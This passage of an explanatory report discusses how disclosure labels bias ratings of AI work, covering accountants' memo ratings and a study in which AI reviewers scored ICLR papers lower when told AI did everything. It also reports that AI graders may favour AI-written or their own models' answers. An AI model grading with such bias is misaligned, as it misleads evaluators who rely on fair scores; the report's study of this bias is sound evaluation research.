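Correcting for this reduces the human memos' lead from 0.3 to about 0.17. Even if the label effect were −0.91, they would still lead by about 0.07. For a label effect of −0.5 to reverse the comparison, accountants would have to suspect the AI memos at least 60 percentage points more often than the human ones. Most of the professionals in earlier tests fell far short of that gap, although the people in Russell and colleagues' study who frequently used AI for writing exceeded it.

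Both corrections assume that the panel resembles the eight accountants and that the label lowers ratings of AI and human memos equally. The evaluator can check the second assumption by calculating the label effect separately for each kind of memo. Neither correction would help if the AI had made an accounting error that nobody noticed.

### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

AI judges don't avoid the problem, but evaluators can test them for bias much more cheaply than they can test people. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI. The researchers replaced only this statement in each paper, then had six AI reviewers rate the versions from 0 to 10.

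One version stated that the authors had used no AI. Others stated that AI had polished the writing, written code or helped with the research. A stronger version stated that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme version stated that AI had done everything.

None of the six reviewers rated a paper significantly lower for the three milder kinds of AI help, but all six gave lower ratings when AI had supposedly done everything. The table shows the change in average rating for the five language-model reviewers, compared with the statement that the authors had used no AI. These reviewers either gave only a rating or wrote a review before rating.

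| AI reviewer | AI agent, rating only | AI agent, after review | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

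In the two columns for the AI agent, only the figures for Sonnet and Argon are statistically significant. The sixth reviewer, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. Its most likely rating fell by 0.11 for the AI agent and by 2.42 when AI had done everything.

The penalty was smaller after a written review in nine of the table's ten comparisons. This suggests that the label matters less when judges have to discuss the work's strengths and weaknesses, as the fifth step above assumes. But Leysen and colleagues didn't test this difference, and several of the changes are tiny.

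It isn't clear what the reviewers objected to in the most extreme statement of AI use. It was the only one that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper, and a reviewer could reasonably worry about research that nobody vouches for. Leysen and colleagues argue that doubt should lead a reviewer to check the work more carefully, not to lower the score. But a reviewer who has only the paper can't rerun the experiments, so some loss of confidence may be fair. In a capability evaluation, that doubt still shouldn't affect the score, for the same reason that experts' past experience shouldn't.

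Even a small penalty can change a decision. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, then disclosed the AI agent's work in one accepted paper at a time. Among the AI reviewers that penalised the agent significantly, disclosure caused the rejection of roughly 8% to 18% of accepted papers. This range excludes rejections that a second review would have caused anyway, since AI reviewers sometimes change their rating of an identical paper.

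The increase for Jev was 13 percentage points when the conference used its most likely rating, but 77 points when the conference used the probability-weighted average of its possible ratings. The average separates papers much more finely, and many accepted papers were only just above the cutoff, so a drop of less than half a point put most of them below it. Evaluators should therefore test whether a label changes the final decision, not only how far it moves the average rating.

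The experiment included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether AI reviewers are more biased than people. It also included no OpenAI models. Ratings varied far more between reviewers than most reviewers' own ratings varied between statements. When the authors had supposedly used no AI, Jev's most likely ratings averaged 8.43 and Claude Haiku's averaged 3.95 for the same papers. An AI judge's scores therefore need a human baseline as much as a professional's scores do.

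AI judges can also be biased towards AI. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automatic grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate GDPval's professionals. It agreed with them 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (71%). But it agreed with them less often about work by OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers connect this to evidence that AI models often favour their own answers.

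Comparing several AI judges might not reveal such a bias. In *Joules-to-GDP*, three small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI judged AI and human work on GDPval tasks, and each pair agreed in 72% to 77% of cases. They may have agreed because they were right, or because they shared a bias toward certain features of AI writing. Comparing their verdicts with those of professionals on the same work would help distinguish these explanations.

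Leysen and colleagues suggest hiding the statement about AI use from AI reviewers. This is easy because an AI judge sees only what the evaluator provides. The judge may still recognise AI writing, since the best models do so much more reliably than most professionals. But evaluators can measure how a label affects an AI judge at very little cost. Leysen and colleagues' 23,652 reviews cost about $1,380, or 6 cents each, whereas a single GDPval comparison took a professional more than an hour.
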